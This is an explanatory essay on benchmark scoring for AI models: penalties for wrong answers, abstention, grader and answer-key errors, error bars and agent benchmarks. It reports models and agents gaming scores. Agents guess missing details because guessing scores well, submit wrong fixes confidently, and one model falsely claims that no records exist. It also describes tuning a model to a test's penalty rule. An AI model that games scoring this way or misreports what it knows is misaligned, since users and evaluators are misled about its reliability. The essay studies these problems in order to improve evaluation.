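A tester can also score each run's answers at the other penalties. Y's answers from the run with a penalty of 3 would score only 6 at a penalty of 9. Y scored 15 when told about that penalty, so its extra caution raised its score. X's answers from the last run would score −27 at a penalty of 3, better than the −37 it got there, so X should have abstained more often at that penalty.

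### Errors by the grader

Model graders have trouble with long or hedged responses. Haas and colleagues found that the SimpleQA grader was inconsistent in marking correct answers with extra detail and approximate numbers. For example, a model asked who governed Assam from February to May 1949 named the right man but added that he stayed in office until 1950. An approximate number might be 180 stars per hour where the reference answer was 200. The team revised the instructions so that the grader judges only the part of a response that directly answers the question.

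These grading mistakes lower the score more when wrong answers carry a penalty of *L* points. If the grader marks an abstention as wrong, the model loses *L* points. If it marks a correct answer as wrong, the model loses 1 + *L* points, because it also loses the point it earned.

Whether a response counts as a wrong answer or an abstention depends partly on how the tester defines them. Ko and colleagues found that the standard grader too readily accepted responses as "not attempted". One model declined to name the first non-Italian winner of a music award, saying there were no clear records, although records existed. The team counts this as wrong because the excuse is false. Under Haas and colleagues' instructions, a model that says it cannot find any information has not attempted the question. The two rules are compatible if the grader distinguishes "I can't find it" from "no record exists",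 but the tester has to state that distinction explicitly.

After Ko and colleagues added examples of such cases to the instructions, the grader's agreement with human experts on whether a response was wrong or not attempted rose from 75% to 98%. The check covered one model's responses, and part of the gain came from giving the grader the experts' definition. Still, a grader that disagrees with the experts on a quarter of these cases could easily distort a penalised score.

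Ko and colleagues also count gibberish as wrong. It would be better to put gibberish and technical failures in a separate category, as McGee and colleagues did with blank responses in their statistics test. A reader is unlikely to mistake broken text for a fact, and counting it as abstention would imply that the model had declined to answer when it hadn't.

### Errors in the answer key

When the reference answer is wrong, a correct answer scores 1 + *L* points less than it should, where *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers every question correctly but the grader marks 3% of the answers wrong, roughly the share of faulty questions that Wei and colleagues estimated for SimpleQA. Its measured accuracy would be 97%. At a penalty of 9, its score would be 0.97 − 9 × 0.03 = 0.70 instead of 1, and at any penalty above about 32, its score would be negative. A test with 3%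 faulty labels therefore can't show whether a model's answers are reliable enough to justify 99% confidence.

Errors in the answer key distort the scores of cautious models most in proportion. In the invented table, with a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, Y gave only 20 wrong answers. If 10 of those were actually right and the key was wrong, correcting the key would raise Y's score from 15 to 25. The same correction would raise X's score from −171 to −161, which would hardly matter.

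SimpleQA Verified shows how much revising an answer key can change a score. Haas and colleagues added acceptable ranges to the numerical answers. Small counts still had to match exactly, but medium-sized quantities could be off by about 1% and very large ones by about 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose from 56.5% to 58.4% after this change, while the number of questions stayed at 1,073.

That model almost never abstained, so its accuracy must have risen by about the same 1.9 points as wrong answers became correct. This change would raise its score by 3.8 points per 100 questions if each wrong answer loses 1 point, and by 19 if each loses 9.

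Before that step, the team had checked 1,218 questions for conflicting sources. It corrected some and removed 145, or 12%, for reasons such as ambiguity. This is far more than 3%, though the checks were different. The share was probably also higher because the team had narrowed the set by favouring questions that three leading models had all answered wrongly. When an answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, so selecting for difficulty tends to collect questions with faulty keys.

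Testers can find wrong answer keys by checking the questions that nearly every model misses. McGee and colleagues flagged every question on which at most one of their 15 models matched the key, then checked those questions against the original exam materials. They found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions on the high-school exam. One of them listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. This check takes little effort, but it misses any wrong key that several models match.

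### How much could be chance?

A different set of equally hard questions would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the standard error, a measure of this variation, beside each score. For accuracy on *n* unrelated questions it is

√(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*)

At 20% accuracy on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, the standard error is 0.6 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error, about ±1.2 points.

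A penalised score varies more, because each wrong answer counts for more. Its standard error is

√((*c* + *L*²*i* − (*c* − *Li*)²)/*n*)

If GPT-5-mini, with 16.0% accuracy and a 20.8% error rate, were asked each question once, the margin of error for its accuracy would be ±1.1 percentage points. For a score that deducts points for wrong answers, the margin would be ±1.8 points per 100 questions at a penalty of 1 and ±11 at a penalty of 9. A test large enough to rank two models by accuracy may therefore be too small to rank them at a high penalty.

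These formulas assume that the questions are unrelated. SimpleQA's 119 questions about Colombian municipalities are related, because a model that can't give one municipality's founding date probably can't give many of the others. Miller accounts for this by grouping related questions into clusters when calculating the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, clustering made the standard error three times as large.

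*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical tests of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

#### Comparing answers question by question

When two models answer the same questions, a tester can compare their results question by question instead of comparing only their totals. Some questions are easy for both models and others are hard for both, and comparing them this way cancels out that shared variation.

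In the always-answer run, Y got 540 questions right and X got 520. If these scores came from separate sets of 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the two-point difference would be ±4.4 points, so Y's lead could easily be chance. If both models answered the same 1,000 questions, only those that one model got right and the other got wrong would affect the difference. If Y alone was right on 50 questions and X alone was right on 30, the margin would shrink to ±1.7 points, and Y's lead would be unlikely to be chance. The margin would shrink less if the models were less alike. With 300 such questions instead of 80, it would be ±3.4 points.

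GPT-5-mini led o4-mini by 1.6 points in the best-guess run. With one answer per question and no pairing, the margin of error would be about ±1.7 points. Kalai and colleagues used a paired test and found that the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was below 1%. Some of the added precision came from averaging two answers to each question.

Averaging the scores from repeated answers to each question helps because a model may answer differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that averaging can reduce the error in a paired comparison on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, from about 4 points to 1 or 2. Miller warns against lowering the setting that controls randomness in the model's output just to get steadier scores, because that can change the score itself.

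*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* also points out that one error bar per model generally can't support every comparison on a leaderboard, because the margin of error depends on which two models a reader compares. Publishing each model's grade on every question would let readers calculate the margin themselves.

### Tuning a model to the test

If developers know that a benchmark deducts one point for each wrong answer, they can train a model to answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. That helps users who want that threshold, but the score won't show how the model behaves when errors carry a larger penalty.

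Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of 100 questions, 60% on another 30 and 10% on the last 30. If it always uses the 50% threshold, it answers the first 70 questions and gets about 56 right and 14 wrong. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it scores 42, the best possible with this knowledge. With a penalty of 9, the same answers score −70, and the model would have scored 20 by answering only the first 40. A tester can check whether a model adjusts its threshold to the penalty by varying the penalty from question to question and stating it each time.

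Keeping test questions private stops a developer from training a model on the exact questions and answers, but not from training it on similar questions under the same scoring rule. Artificial Analysis found a close match between public and private net scores, but this doesn't rule out tuning a model to the penalty for wrong answers, which would raise both scores equally.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from correcting errors in the answer key. Haas and colleagues could repair SimpleQA only because OpenAI had published it. A sensible compromise is to publish some questions and keep the rest private, with both sets drawn from the same source.

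### When is accuracy the right headline?

Accuracy is enough on a multiple-choice test with no option to abstain, because a penalty for wrong answers can't change the ranking there. It is also the natural measure of knowledge alone, if the tester tells every model to answer every question. For example, a researcher comparing two sets of training data may not care how cautious the resulting models are.

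Accuracy is also a good headline score when a program checks every answer before anyone uses it. If a formal proof checker rejects a model's faulty proof, the user has lost some computing time and can ask again, so a wrong attempt is little worse than an abstention. But the check has to be available in actual use as well as in the test. A coding benchmark may have reliable hidden tests, while a programmer who receives the same fix from the model may have none.

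Accuracy has practical advantages as well. Nobody has to choose a penalty, and disagreement about whether a response was wrong or not attempted doesn't affect accuracy. With a penalty of 9, marking a correct answer wrong lowers the penalized score by 10 points but accuracy by only one. These are good reasons to keep publishing accuracy, along with the error rate.

### Agents and code

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as editing files or updating a database, instead of only replying. Most agent benchmarks score whether the agent completed the task, so a wrong result and an admission of failure both score zero. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives an example from the benchmark AgentBench in which a request leaves out a record number. The agent can guess the number and get full credit if the database ends up in the right state. Asking for the number uses time and may leave the task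 unfinished, so under most current scoring, guessing scores at least as well as asking.

*Confident and Wrong*, a study of agents that fix software, reports how often each agent submitted a fix and how often it submitted one that worked. The table's figure for wrong fixes is the first number minus the second. The last column applies a penalty of 1 for each wrong fix.

| Model | Working fix | Wrong fix | No submission | Score per 100 tasks |
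|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% | 56% | 0% | −12 |
| Llama 4 | 18% | 81% | 1% | −63 |
| Gemini | 50% | 20% | 30% | 30 |

Gemini leads GPT-5 by only six points when scored on working fixes alone. But GPT-5 submitted almost three times as many wrong fixes, each of which someone would have to find. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) also identifies tasks on which an agent submitted a wrong fix in all five runs. These wrong fixes tended to resemble one another, so rerunning the agent and checking for agreement would often fail to expose them.

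An agent that leaves a problem unfixed may have stalled rather than recognised its limits. *AgentAbstain* (2026) therefore requires a signal, such as a refusal, a request for clarification or a warning about the problem. It tests agents on pairs of tasks, one where the agent should act and one where it should abstain. Agents get credit only for handling both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always abstains scores zero.

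In *AgentAbstain*, agents avoided the harmful action but gave no explanation in about 18% of the runs that called for abstention. The paper counts these runs as failures because the user has nothing to act on. Giving them half credit would barely change the ranking of the 17 models. Full credit would change it more and raise Kimi K2.5's score by 24 points. Full credit would also reward agents for getting stuck, so giving none seems better, but publishing the results under all three scoring rules lets readers decide.

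Doing nothing can also be the right outcome. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) includes software issues that someone has already fixed, where the agent should leave the code alone. It reports abstention on these separately from abstention on issues that still need work. Otherwise, an agent could gain credit by doing nothing. *Designing for Doubt* cites a test by Zhu and colleagues in which an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38% on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, beating GPT-4o.

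Some newer tests are stricter about errors but still don't reward admitting failure. Artificial Analysis runs a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, whose current version gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. An agent that submits nothing also gets no credit, so submitting a doubtful document can't score worse than submitting nothing. To change that, the benchmark would have to score work with a material hallucination below zero or give some credit for reporting that the work could not be completed.

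### Who publishes error and abstention rates?

Artificial Analysis publishes three measures for each model on AA-Omniscience. Readers can calculate the error rate from any two of them, but the abstention rate is harder to work out because some answers are partly correct. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives both accuracy and error rates for SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 as a source for the net score. The Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard leaves out abstention.

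Google's SimpleQA Verified ranks models by F-score but also reports accuracy and the share of questions attempted, so readers can work out the shares of correct, wrong and unanswered questions and rank the models differently. In Haas and colleagues' 2025 results, GPT-4o came fifth of 13 models and Claude Opus 4 came seventh. GPT-4o answered 34% of the questions correctly and 63% wrongly, while Opus 4 answered 19% correctly and 16% wrongly. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer would move Opus 4 up to fourth place, well ahead of GPT-4o.
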